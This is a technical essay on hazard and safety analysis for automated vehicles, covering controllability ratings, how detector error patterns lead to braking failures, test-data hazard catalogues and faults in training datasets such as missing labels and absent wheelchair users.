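In a driverless car, no driver can take over. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that other road users often have little power to prevent the harm either. A car waiting in the lane might move out of the way, but a recovery truck with its crew outside could not. The simplest approach is to rate every such event C3. This is cautious, but it means developers get no credit for a backup system that can safely stop the car.

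In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose two ratings, transferability and predictability, to replace the driver's reaction in vehicles that have no driver. Transferability describes how well the vehicle can hand over to a fallback system that brings it to a safe state in time. Predictability describes how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour before they have to commit to a response. Several of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

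Transferability ranges from T0, a seamless switch to a fully redundant system, to T3, no usable fallback. A vehicle that can reliably reach the hard shoulder might be T1, and one that can only stop in its lane might be T2. Developers test transferability by injecting faults and recording how quickly the vehicle detects each one, how long it takes to reach a safe state and where it stops. They assign the class from the lower confidence bound of the success rate, so that a few lucky tests do not result in a good rating.

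On a particular road, a vehicle may achieve less than its designers claim. If they claim class T1 but the hard shoulder is blocked, the vehicle may achieve only T2. Shinde and colleagues record this as a gap of one class. The developers must then qualify the claim, test further or keep the vehicle off such roads. A gap of two classes makes the claim invalid for those conditions unless the developers change the design or the operational design domain.

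For predictability, Shinde and colleagues measure four things:

- whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in that situation;
- whether its intention becomes clear early enough;
- whether its signals match its movements;
- whether it brakes or swerves abruptly for no visible reason.

The worst of the four results determines the class, from P0 to P3. Abrupt braking for a pedestrian who was hidden from view does not count against the vehicle.

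The two ratings then combine into one controllability class:

$$C_u = \min(3,\; T + \Delta_P)$$

Here $\Delta_P$ is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3, so a truck rated T1 and P2 would be C2. Developers may not use the same fallback both to lower the controllability class and as a safety measure to meet the resulting ASIL, unless the fallback is part of the original system definition and they can justify relying on it.

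Shinde and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and have not calibrated it against data on real hazardous events. They also list alternatives, including taking the worse of the two classes, and the choice can decide whether a hazard stays in the SOTIF analysis. A vehicle rated T0 and P1 is C0 under their formula, which would remove the hazard, but C1 under the worse-class rule, which would keep it. They intend the combined class to support the ordinary controllability rating, not replace it, so a team should not drop a hazard based on the combined class alone.

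Transferability also fits malfunctions better than the hazards that SOTIF covers. A fallback can start only once something in the vehicle detects that it is needed. If the detector misses the recovery truck and reports a clear road with high confidence, nothing triggers the fallback. The vehicle could switch to its backup in every fault-injection test and still drive into the truck. For a SOTIF hazard, developers would therefore have to include missed objects in the tests and show that an independent sensor or check starts the fallback in time.

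## Tracing a hazard back to model errors and the conditions that trigger them

After rating a hazard, a team knows how long the car's braking can fail before somebody might get hurt, but not what could make it fail. The team then works out which wrong outputs of a system component lead to the hazardous behaviour, and which conditions on the road produce those outputs.

### Searching from both ends

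ISO's 2019 text describes two searches a team can run in parallel. One starts from a component's known limits and looks for scenarios where they matter. For example, an engineer who knows that a camera performs badly when it faces a bright light can ask when a car would drive towards such a light with something in its way. One answer might be when a recovery truck is in front of a low sun.

In the other search, the team starts from a list of conditions and foreseeable misuses and considers which limits each one could expose. In one of ISO's examples, a heavy woollen coat affects the performance of ultrasonic sensors. Working through the ways pedestrians differ might lead the team to consider clothing, which they might never think of if they began with the sensor's data sheet.

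ISO has separate lists of triggering conditions for algorithms and for sensors and actuators. The list for algorithms covers the surroundings, the road, the behaviour of drivers and other road users, and unusual situations such as a construction site, a wrong-way driver or a traffic jam with an emergency corridor. The list for sensors and actuators includes weather, glare, poor reflections, vibration and other mechanical disturbance, and interference from other vehicles' radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A team can also combine conditions from different observed scenarios into a scenario nobody has observed yet.

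With a learned detector, the first search often has little to start from, because nobody knows the detector's limits until they have tested it. Analysts then have to rely more on the second search, and its results depend on the list.

### A catalogue of difficult images

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) presents a list of this kind for cameras, which researchers at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology produced using HAZOP. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer-vision experts worked on it for a year and identified more than 900 possible hazards. The list is meant for checking test data by counting how many of the listed hazards appear in a set of images.

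Zendel and colleagues tested whether the entries describe real difficulties by marking the hazards in two public data sets, Middlebury and KITTI, and running six stereo-matching algorithms, which estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras. The algorithms did worse at the marked hazards than on average. A follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), covered five data sets and nine algorithms, and the images with listed hazards again tended to be the difficult ones. By the time of Zendel's dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, the list had more than 1,000 entries.

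These results support the list for stereo matching, but they are weaker evidence for using it with a learned detector, which can also fail on images that no expert would call difficult. Conditions can also combine, as with the truck against the sun, and 1,000 entries give almost half a million pairs. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns of this combinatorial explosion when testers try to cover the list systematically. Czarnecki and Kuwajima still recommend CV-HAZOP as a source of conditions for testing a detector.

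### What a wrong output does further along the chain

A detector's output can be wrong in several ways, and the effect of each error depends on the programs that use the output. These programs usually include a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame.

| Deviation | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The detector does not mark the recovery truck | The tracker drops the truck and the car keeps its speed |
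| Invented | The detector marks a shadow as a vehicle | The car brakes for nothing and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Misclassified | The detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian | The car expects the cyclist to move at walking pace and pulls out in front |
| Misplaced | The detector places a vehicle too far away | The car brakes too gently |
| Late | The result arrives half a second after the image | The car reacts to a position that is out of date |
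| Unstable | The box jumps about or keeps disappearing | The tracker estimates the wrong speed, or the car brakes and releases repeatedly |

In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed an early method for the third row, Classification Failure Mode and Effects Analysis. In traditional failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace each one to its effects. The 2019 method treats each possible confusion between classes as a failure mode, so a team can judge the risk of mistaking a pedestrian for road surface separately from the risk of mistaking a car for a lorry.

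The size of an error matters as well as its type. In the braking example of Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the car calculates the braking it needs from its own speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. If it underestimates its speed by a fraction $\eta_v$, its braking falls short by a fraction $\eta_a$, where

$$\eta_v = 1 - \sqrt{1-\eta_a}$$

A speed estimate that is 7% too low therefore reduces braking by 14%, which is harmless in this scenario because the car keeps correcting itself. But if the detector always places the vehicle six metres too far away, the car aims to stop one metre beyond the vehicle's rear bumper and hits it at about 1.4 metres per second.

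Engineers can measure a detector's errors by comparing its output with what was really there. A program that predicts how other road users will move has no single correct answer to match, since a car at a junction might turn or go straight on. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count it as an error if the program leaves out a likely future, such as the turn. They judge a planner by how far its actions depart from the desired driving policy.

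### Why one missed frame is harmless

Suppose the car is braking comfortably from 10 metres per second, at 1 metre per second squared, when its detector misses the stationary vehicle in one frame. If a frame lasts a tenth of a second, the car travels about a metre without braking and speeds up slightly. It then has to brake at 1.04 metres per second squared instead of 1, a difference nobody on board would notice.

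A single missed detection may have no effect in practice, because a typical tracker keeps tracking an object for several frames after the last detection and drops it only if the misses continue. The danger comes from misses that persist or add up during one approach to the object. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call a series of errors over time an *error sequence*. They use the term *hazardous error pattern* for a rule that identifies the dangerous sequences, such as "at least so many misses in so many frames".

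Two detectors with the same average miss rate can differ greatly in how often they cause a car to fail to brake. Each might miss a stationary vehicle in 1% of the frames that contain one. If the first misses frames at random, the chance of 19 or more misses in 150 frames is less than one in a hundred trillion. If the second detects 99 out of 100 vehicles in every frame but never detects the hundredth, the car fails to brake in one approach out of 100.

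### From the brakes back to the detector

The number 19 comes from the severity analysis, in which a collision becomes possible once braking stops in 19 of the 150 time steps. Let $\rho$ be the set of steps in which braking stops, and $|\rho|$ the number of steps in that set. The hazardous pattern at the brakes is then

$$P_{\text{brakes}} = \{\rho \subseteq \{1,\dots,150\} : |\rho| \ge 19\}$$

To carry this pattern back to the detector, they borrow the idea of a weakest precondition from program verification. It is the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees a particular result. Programmers normally use it to find every input that leads to a correct result, while Czarnecki and Kuwajima use it to find every error sequence that leads to a dangerous one. They work backwards through one component at a time:

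1. **From the brakes to the tracker's output.** If the tracker reports no vehicle, the driving policy treats the road as clear and the car accelerates or holds its speed. This is exactly what the model means by an interruption of braking. Each step in which the tracker has lost the vehicle is therefore a step without braking, and the hazardous pattern is the same: 19 or more lost steps.
2. **From the tracker's output to the detector's output.** The tracker can bridge some of the detector's misses but never adds any. If it loses the vehicle in at least 19 steps, the detector must have missed it in at least 19 frames.

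The second step does not work in reverse, since the tracker may bridge many of the misses. The exact set of dangerous sequences would be difficult to write down, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace it with a larger, simpler set that contains all of them. This gives an upper limit on the risk:

$$P(\text{19 or more steps without braking}) \;\le\; P(\text{19 or more missed frames})$$

If fewer than 19 of the 150 frames are misses, the detector's misses cannot cause a collision in this scenario. With 19 or more misses, a collision is not ruled out but may still be very unlikely. The limit is cautious partly because of rounding, since 19 frames last 1.9 seconds and the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 1.97 seconds.

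Combining two worst cases that do not occur together gives a larger safety margin. At the very start of the approach, the tracker cannot compensate for misses because it has not yet found the vehicle, but two seconds without braking do no harm that early. Near the end, two seconds without braking could cause a crash, but by then the tracker is usually following the vehicle and can bridge some of the gap. If it bridges nine frames, 19 misses in a row stop the braking for only one second.

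For the most severe class of collision, Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a limit of 36 steps at the brakes but 35 frames at the detector, although their own argument implies that the two should be equal. Both limits are also calculated from the 3.57-second threshold, which appears to be wrong. With a threshold of 3.37 seconds, both limits are 34.

Like the severity limits, the derivation ignores reaction delays, and it assumes that the car measures its speed and the distance exactly. Engineers have to recalculate the limit of 19 if the car may brake slightly too gently, because it then has less room to make up for an interruption. Czarnecki and Kuwajima applied their approach to six scenarios and found two other useful kinds of pattern: errors in consecutive steps and errors at the beginning of a scenario.

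### The check in simulation

The limit of 16 missed frames that Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked in simulation comes from this derivation. The software they used runs a learned detector on lidar scans, and the simulated car is modelled on a 2015 Lincoln MKZ. For this car, the model allows seven missed frames, and the tracker bridges another nine once it has found the vehicle.

To test the limit, the researchers deleted the detections of the stationary vehicle between the detector and the tracker, at the moment the model identified as most dangerous. All 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer. Testing random error sequences without the model would probably have taken orders of magnitude more runs, because the researchers would not have known which sequences and moments mattered.

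For the safety argument, however, Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, the length of the approach in this test. The threshold of 24 comes from the simulation, where crashes began at that many missed frames, but the derivation guarantees safety only up to 16. The simulations covered only single, uninterrupted runs of misses at one point in the approach and relied on the model for everything else. To keep the guarantee, a team would have to treat 17 misses as potentially hazardous and set a stricter requirement for the detector.

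Developers can also use a search program, instead of a model, to find inputs that make the simulated car crash. The program may look for any crash or the most likely one, or estimate the probability of a crash. This works on the actual software, including parts too complicated to model, but finding no crash does not prove that none is possible. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest combining the two approaches. An advantage of deriving a limit from a model is that the supplier of a detector can test against it without having the rest of the car.

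### A planner whose limits engineers can read

The derivation works for the driving policy and the tracker because people wrote their rules. Engineers can often find insufficiencies in such components just by reading the design. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) does this for a program that plans a car's path on German motorways. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner uses a mathematical model of the car to calculate the best path for the next six seconds, subject to constraints such as staying in the lane and avoiding collisions.

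Several insufficiencies follow directly from the specification:

| What the design contains | Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| A path of six seconds | The car may be too fast to stop for an obstacle just beyond the path | A stationary queue on a stretch with no speed limit |
| A simple model of the tyres | The car may be unable to follow the planned path | Ice, oil or gravel |
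| No constraint for vehicles behind in the same lane | Sudden braking may cause a collision from behind | A vehicle following too closely |
| No rule for forming an emergency corridor | The car may block an ambulance | A traffic jam |

An engineer can check the first row with a short calculation, without running the planner. At 130 km/h, the planner's top speed, the car covers about 217 metres in six seconds. The specification allows roads so slippery that the car can brake at only about 1.5 metres per second squared. On such a road the car would need more than 440 metres to stop from top speed, so the planner must set a lower speed there.

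The planner also reports whether each calculation found the best path, found a usable path that is not the best, proved that no permitted path exists, or found no path even though one may exist. Proof that no permitted path exists points to conditions such as a wrong-way driver or an animal running onto the road. The last result comes from an unpredictable numerical problem, so Conrad and Schildbach know of no specific triggering condition for it, and explicit rules therefore do not reveal every cause.

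Engineers also need to simulate cases where several extreme values coincide, such as the strongest permitted side wind on the most steeply banked road. Because there were so many combinations, Conrad and Schildbach considered only pairs of extremes, and they regard their findings as potential insufficiencies until someone runs the simulations. They also assume that the planner receives correct information about the road and other vehicles, so the analysis does not cover cases where the system fails to detect a truck.

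When engineers know the cause, they can choose a specific remedy and judge its side effects. Conrad and Schildbach found that the planner and the program that steers the car along the planned path might work against each other and make the car oscillate. They solve this by keeping the first four steps of the previous path unchanged. This delays the planner's reaction by 200 milliseconds, which they consider acceptable because human drivers typically take 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react.

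### When there is no rule to read

A learned detector has no rule like the six-second limit that an engineer could question, since none of its weights is a rule about trucks or sunlight. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore trace the hazard back only as far as the detector's output. They treat the sensor and detector together as a source of errors whose probability depends on the conditions, and they estimate that probability from tests.

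Even this requires an output that people can interpret. In a system made up mostly of neural networks, one network may pass the next a long list of numbers with no agreed meaning, so nobody can tell from the list whether the network missed a truck. Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that their derivation does not work for such systems, even if developers have divided them into modules.

Engineers can still look for causes by examining the detector's failures. They might collect every approach in which it missed a vehicle too often, group similar images and look for what each group has in common. If many images in a group show trucks from the side, the angle is a possible cause. To test this, the engineers can photograph the same truck from several angles in the same light. Without such a test, they might blame the angle when the cause is the reflective tape on the sides of recovery trucks.

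Grouping can only explain failures that appear in the test data. The results also depend on what counts as similar, since grouping the same images by weather or by vehicle type can lead to different suspected causes. Problems in the training data can explain why a group exists, but finding them takes a separate analysis.

### Analysing test results under ISO/PAS 8800

The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the safety analysis of AI systems, with a subclause on "safety analysis based on the results of testing". The draft leaves the hazard and risk analysis of the vehicle to other standards, such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and its own analysis concentrates on insufficiencies in the AI system.

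According to Abbaspour and colleagues in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, safety analysis aims to find faults and errors that could violate the system's safety requirements, analyse their causes, and develop measures to prevent them or limit their effects. These measures can include changes to the model, the data, the development process or the requirements. The results can also lead to new tests. For a learned component, analysis and testing have to alternate because many of the errors that need explaining appear only in tests.

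The recommended techniques include HAZOP and STPA, as well as fault trees and Bayesian networks. In a fault tree, engineers put the unwanted event at the top and work down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima adapt this by using patterns over time, such as "19 or more missed frames", in place of single failures. For a car that can brake wrongly because of missed frames or because it underestimates its own speed, they simplify the tree to

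$$P(\text{hazardous braking}) \approx P(\text{too many misses}) + P(\text{speed estimate too low})$$

They can leave out the case where both happen, because each is rare and the two are independent in their system. If each occurs in one approach out of 10,000, both occur in one out of 100 million. The same reasoning would be dangerous for a camera and a lidar meant to back each other up, since thick fog can impair both. For those sensors, engineers have to define a joint error pattern and estimate its probability directly.

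Abbaspour and colleagues use a similar cause tree for the car that wrongly offers hands-off driving on a road beside a motorway. They trace the resulting collision back to a possible hidden problem in what the model has learned. Engineers can then link each cause at the bottom of the tree to triggering events and to a class of scenarios for testing. "A learning problem" is too vague to test, so the team has to divide it further until it reaches a cause such as "the model confuses the two roads when satellite positioning is five metres off".

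### A small Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can show how strongly different conditions contribute to an error. Engineers draw an arrow from each suspected cause to its effect and attach probabilities to every combination of causes. The following figures are invented. Suppose that the sun is low in 10% of approaches to a stationary truck and that 2% of the trucks stand side-on, independently of the sun. Tests give these probabilities that the detector misses the truck for a dangerously long time:

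| | Truck facing along the road | Truck side-on |
|---|---|---|
| **Sun high** | 0.1% | 5% |
| **Sun low** | 1% | 60% |

Weighting each figure by how often its combination occurs gives an overall failure rate of 0.4%. A side-on truck against a low sun occurs in only one approach out of 500 but accounts for 30% of all failures. Switching the function off when the sun is low would leave a failure rate half as high in the remaining approaches. Training the detector to find side-on trucks as reliably as the others would have about the same effect, without restricting when people can use the function.

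These conclusions depend on the arrows in the network being correct. If all the test drives in low sun used a car with a dirty windscreen, the effect of the dirt would appear in the network as an effect of the sun. Switching the function off in low sun would not help drivers with dirty windscreens at noon.

### Do engineers have to find the trigger?

ISO 21448 requires engineers to identify triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always possible for a learned detector, or necessary for safety. A detector may miss an object because of what surrounds it, or because of image noise that nobody can describe in words. To prove the cause, engineers would need a second image that differs only in the suspected condition, and they often cannot produce one. They can add artificial fog to a set of images and count the extra misses, but many other conditions are harder to add.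 Czarnecki and Kuwajima also found that methods for explaining a network's individual decisions were not yet good enough to help with vehicle safety.

They propose dividing the expected driving conditions into classes, measuring how often hazardous error patterns occur in each, and adding up the risk, weighted by how often a car encounters each class. This method doesn't require knowing why the detector fails. It builds on their earlier paper *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which set out how to connect the safety of the whole vehicle with the performance of its perception components.

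This is a reasonable way to estimate the total risk, but the total can be low even if the car fails every time in a particular condition. Under ISO's 2019 text, a low probability across all cars on the road is not enough for acceptance if a specific situation systematically leads to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is a particular structure that always makes an emergency-braking system brake too hard. Such a structure might hardly affect the national average, but a commuter who passes it twice a day would face the danger every time.

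Knowing the trigger also makes the problem easier to fix, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge. If a team knows only that its detector fails too often in the class "stationary vehicles, clear weather", it can collect more images of everything in that class, or keep the car off the road in clear weather. Once it knows that the detector fails on side-on trucks, it can collect images of those.

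## Finding hazards in the data and the training process

A detector may miss side-on trucks because its training images contain hardly any. Training examples determine much of the detector's behavior, as written rules do in a program, so engineers have to search them for faults too. These faults include missing classes of example, which act like missing rules, and repeated labeling errors, which act like wrong rules.

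Training data is only partly comparable to code. A detector trained without examples of trams might mark a tram as a bus or miss it completely, and an analyst cannot tell which from the data alone. One wrong line of code can affect every trip, but one wrong label among a million has almost no effect, so the data faults that matter most are those that recur under particular conditions, such as at night or behind parked cars.

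### From collecting images to checking the model

An annex to ISO's 2019 text describes off-line training, which is finished before the model goes into a car. Developers collect recordings from test tracks, simulations and ordinary roads. Annotators label the recordings, and somebody checks the labels. A training program then sets the model's weights. The developers test the model on the training data and then on a second database, collected and annotated separately. In practice, they often split a single collection into training and test images instead.

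A failure at any of these steps can end in a collision:

| Step | Failure | Model error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Test drivers record no roadworks at night | The detector misses workers in reflective clothing | The car hits a worker |
| Labelling | Annotators skip pedestrians half hidden by parked cars | The detector ignores such pedestrians | The car brakes too late for a child who steps out |
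| Splitting | Frames from one video go into both the training and the test images | Tests hide a high miss rate on unfamiliar roads | Developers release the detector, and a car hits a stopped vehicle |
| Training | The program mirrors images to get more examples but keeps the old labels | The detector confuses "keep left" with "keep right" | The car passes a traffic island on the wrong side and meets oncoming traffic |
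| Checking | Reviewers look only at the boxes that annotators drew | Missing labels stay in the data, and the detector misses similar objects | The car hits a cyclist |

Uneven data collection may explain some differences in detection accuracy between groups of people. According to The Engineer's *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems*, researchers at King's College London tested pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 images. Detection was almost 20% more accurate for adults than for children, and just over 7.5% more accurate for people with light skin than for people with darker skin. The university says a major cause of the skin-tone gap is the shortage of darker-skinned people in the main image collections. The age gap is harder to interpret because children also take up less of the image than adults at the same distance.

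Errors in splitting data into training and test sets, known as leakage, make a model look better than it is. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets in which the recording cars often return to the same places. When researchers put different places in the training and test sets, models that draw road maps from sensor data scored significantly lower.

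ISO warns that a model that does well on its training data may have learned a coincidental correlation instead of the essential features. Testing the model on a separate database can reveal this, but not if both databases come from the same routes and follow the same labelling rules. For the traffic-sign detector, Hawkins has people outside the development team create the final test data and deliberately include difficult combinations, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light.

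### How missing labels change a detector

Missing labels are harder to find than false ones because a reviewer has to search the whole image instead of checking inside an existing box. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) makes this point about KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. The study focused on pedestrians without a box but also found 85 boxes marked "pedestrian" with no pedestrian inside.

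In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel KITTI and three other datasets. Several people marked every object they could see, and at least 11 then judged what each object was. Experts checked samples of the old and new labels. The original labels omitted 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, another dataset of street scenes. The new labels still omitted 11.6% and 3.8%, respectively. Wrong classes were much rarer than missing boxes.

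The KITTI figure includes many small objects, and some in regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked "don't care". If we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators could identify with high confidence, the new labels added 961 objects to KITTI, or 2.4% of the original number. These omissions are probably more worrying for a safety team, since an object that looks large is often close.

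The researchers then scored detectors against both sets of labels using average precision, a score out of 100 that accounts for missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. The rankings on KITTI were therefore not stable, although Penquitt and colleagues call the rankings across the four collections "largely stable". The KITTI rankings probably changed because the detectors trained on KITTI had learned to leave out what its annotators left out.

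In another experiment, *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) deliberately removed some labels from KITTI and BDD, a second driving collection, added false ones and made others noisy. Removing labels did the most harm in both collections, whatever the amount of training data. Neither study shows how often a car would fail to brake, because both use overall scores in which a distant parked car counts as much as a child in the road. To find that out, a safety team would have to repeat the experiment and count the misses that last long enough to be dangerous.

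Software can help find missing labels by running a detector over the images and flagging objects that have no matching label. In Penquitt and colleagues' tests, the best method ranked the flagged objects by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it found 44% of the label errors, and 28% of its flags were correct. Three methods that were more elaborate did worse, although such methods had looked good in earlier tests with artificial errors.

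### Failure mode analysis of the training process

ISO's 2019 text recommends process failure mode and effects analysis (PFMEA) to find and remove sources of bias and limitation in off-line training. PFMEA examines the steps in making a product rather than the product's parts. For each step, analysts ask how it could go wrong, what would result, why it might happen and whether anyone would notice. ISO lists these issues to consider: the coverage and diversity of the vehicles and drivers, routes and driving conditions, structured tests, annotation and annotation checks.

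Analysts usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores into a risk priority number. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied such an analysis to the development of image generators, including the preparation of their training data. With invented scores, three rows for a pedestrian detector could look like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
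|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators skip half-hidden pedestrians | 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 |
| A software fault deletes the labels from one night's recordings | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Boxes are a few pixels too wide | 2 | 9 | 6 | 108 |

The last two rows have the same number, although one failure could kill somebody and the other is mostly a nuisance, so a team should look at severity separately. Occurrence is also awkward to score for data. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) defines its occurrence scale by frequency, from below 0.01% to above 5%. This works for a labelling slip that annotators repeat thousands of times, but a decision to record only in daylight happens once and affects every car that uses the model. The team has to say whether its score measures the chance of making that decision or how often cars will drive at night.

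*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting list of 18 types of annotation error, derived from interviews with 20 experts from companies and research institutes in Europe. One interviewee had used a list of classes from the United States that did not include trams. Another did not know whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. A third warned against drawing boxes too small, because underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. Several errors started outside the annotation team. For example, a carmaker's requirements could pass through several companies and reach the annotators incomplete.

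A safety expert at a carmaker called the list a "failure-mode catalogue", and it is useful as one. The researchers began with 64 codes and dropped those that came up three times or fewer in the interviews. That is a reasonable way to find common problems, but a hazard analysis also needs the rare ones that could kill people. One of the four practitioners who reviewed the list suggested adding severity and probability, which Saeeda and colleagues plan to do.

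### The dataset safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to look for possible insufficiencies in a dataset, find their root causes and judge whether the insufficiencies could lead the AI system to violate a safety requirement. They repeat this as the dataset develops and when new problems appear while the car is in operation.

The analysis starts from the AI system's safety requirements, the definition of its input space and a list of properties that the data should have. Abbaspour and colleagues give nine from the standard: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Analysts can turn each property into a question, such as whether the images include obstacles close to the car (completeness) or whether test images come from the same streets as training images (independence).

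The result is a set of dataset requirements, each with a countermeasure and a link to the safety requirement it supports. In Hawkins's case, the detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames with one within 80 metres. The vehicle has to drive in heavy rain, but the dataset contained too few images of it. The developers therefore used generative AI to add rain to existing images, and people checked a random sample of the results. This countermeasure needs its own analysis, because artificial rain that looks real to people may still differ from the effect of real rain on camera images.

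Such an analysis should also catch that Hawkins's dataset lacks signs that exist only in Britain. The vehicle is meant for British roads, but the images come from Germany. The developers removed German signs that do not exist in Britain, which satisfied the requirement that every sign in the images be British but did not add the missing ones. Under a separate requirement, the dataset must have equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, yet the account of how the developers checked this mentions only shortages of wildlife signs and a surplus of speed limit signs.

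Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show how developers could automatically test whether a dataset meets its requirements. One requirement asks for at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. Their test passes a set of 11,000 annotated images and fails one in which only 9,500 of the 11,000 are annotated. This would catch a breakdown in annotation, but it could also pass 11,000 annotated images of empty motorways. Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. A dataset could meet it without including any partly hidden pedestrians. To protect people who step out from behind parked cars, the requirement would also need to set a minimum number of partly hidden pedestrians.

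They recommend combining several methods of analysis. They think HAZOP and STPA suit the early stages, when a team is deciding what data it needs, while fault trees and failure mode analysis suit the later design and production of the dataset.

### A HAZOP in three levels

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extended HAZOP to data and training before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. It applies the method, called HILLS, to an underwater robot that has to find and enter a dock by itself. A camera supplies images, a learned detector called YOLO locates the dock, and a planning program chooses the path. The analysis covers only perception, although the full project also used reinforcement learning to control the robot's motion.

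HILLS divides the system into three levels and applies guide words at each:

| Level | What the team examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The user, the hardware and the data passing between parts | No camera data arrives, and the robot follows an erratic path |
| Machine-learning life cycle | Collection, labelling, preparation, settings and deployment | A person labels an image wrongly, and prediction accuracy falls |
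| Inside the model | Layers or groups of layers | A badly set layer discards part of the image |

The system level works like an ordinary HAZOP, but at the life-cycle level some guide words need new meanings because they apply to data. "More" and "less", which in a chemical plant can mean too much or too little water, mean a large or a smaller amount of data in HILLS. "Part of", which normally means a qualitative change, becomes an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also add "wrong", "invalid" and "incomplete", as well as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label.

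"More" and "less" are most useful when analysts apply them to one kind of example at a time. Adding a million images of clear water at noon, for example, increases the amount of training data but reduces the share that shows murky water. None of the sample rows printed in the paper uses either word, and the only row on data collection concerns an attacker who contaminates the images. The full tables are in an online repository.

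Qi and colleagues call a deviation at the two lower levels a "latent hazard" because it involves no contact with hardware and cannot lead directly to an accident. For example, a wrong label does no harm by itself, but it can lower the detector's accuracy, and the robot may then misidentify an obstacle, fail to turn and hit it. The sample tables do not follow the definition strictly, since they list a lost position estimate as a latent hazard even when a broken sensor is the cause.

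The hardest part is connecting the levels. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, so a team that finds "no localisation" at one level would consider "no action" at another. They admit this works only in the ideal case, since two experts may describe the same cause in different words. Their alternative is a Bayesian network linking threats, causes and remedies across the levels, but experts would have to supply its structure and probabilities. The paper's network uses only illustrative numbers, and the researchers leave its practical use open.

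They also assume that remedies are easier at higher levels, so a team may stop once it has dealt with every hazard there. A team that gives the robot acoustic guidance as a backup might therefore never examine the labels. This saves work, but the faulty labels stay in the dataset and could cause trouble in another robot that has no backup. The case study shows that a team can apply the method to one system, but it does not compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP.

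### Wheelchair users who are missing from the data

Suppose a city car's detector was trained on images that show people only on foot. A wheelchair user crosses the road at night, lower than a standing adult and with no visible walking movement. The detector does not recognise the person until the car is 10 metres away. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car that needs half a second to react covers 6.9 of those metres before it brakes. Even braking at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the person at about 43 km/h.

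Such a collision could kill the wheelchair user, who may be unable to get out of the way, so the hazard needs further analysis. DREDF's *A wheelchair user crossed the street*, from an American disability-rights organisation, mentions modelling and anecdotes of automated vehicles that sped up instead of stopping for wheelchair users. This evidence makes the scenario plausible but doesn't show how often it happens. Human drivers also endanger wheelchair users. Streetsblog California's *Disabled People Are Dying in America's Crosswalks But We're Not Counting Them* (2024) cites a Georgetown University count of 528 wheelchair users killed in traffic between 2006 and 2012. Their risk of death was about 36% higher than that of pedestrians on foot.

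Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. In an invented example, one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses half of them but only 1% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is

$$0.998 \times 1\% + 0.002 \times 50\% \approx 1.1\%$$

which hardly differs from 1%. If the test images contain no wheelchair users either, the tests show nothing at all. An analyst may not be able to find the gap by counting labels. According to *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of people with mobility aids, driving datasets generally do not distinguish pedestrians with such aids from those without.

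The team then has to find out which fault the data has. If the collection contains no wheelchair users, the team needs to add images of them. If wheelchair users appear but have no boxes around them, annotators have to label the existing images again. Annotators might also have labelled wheelchair users as cyclists, in which case the detector could find the person but the car might predict the wrong movement.

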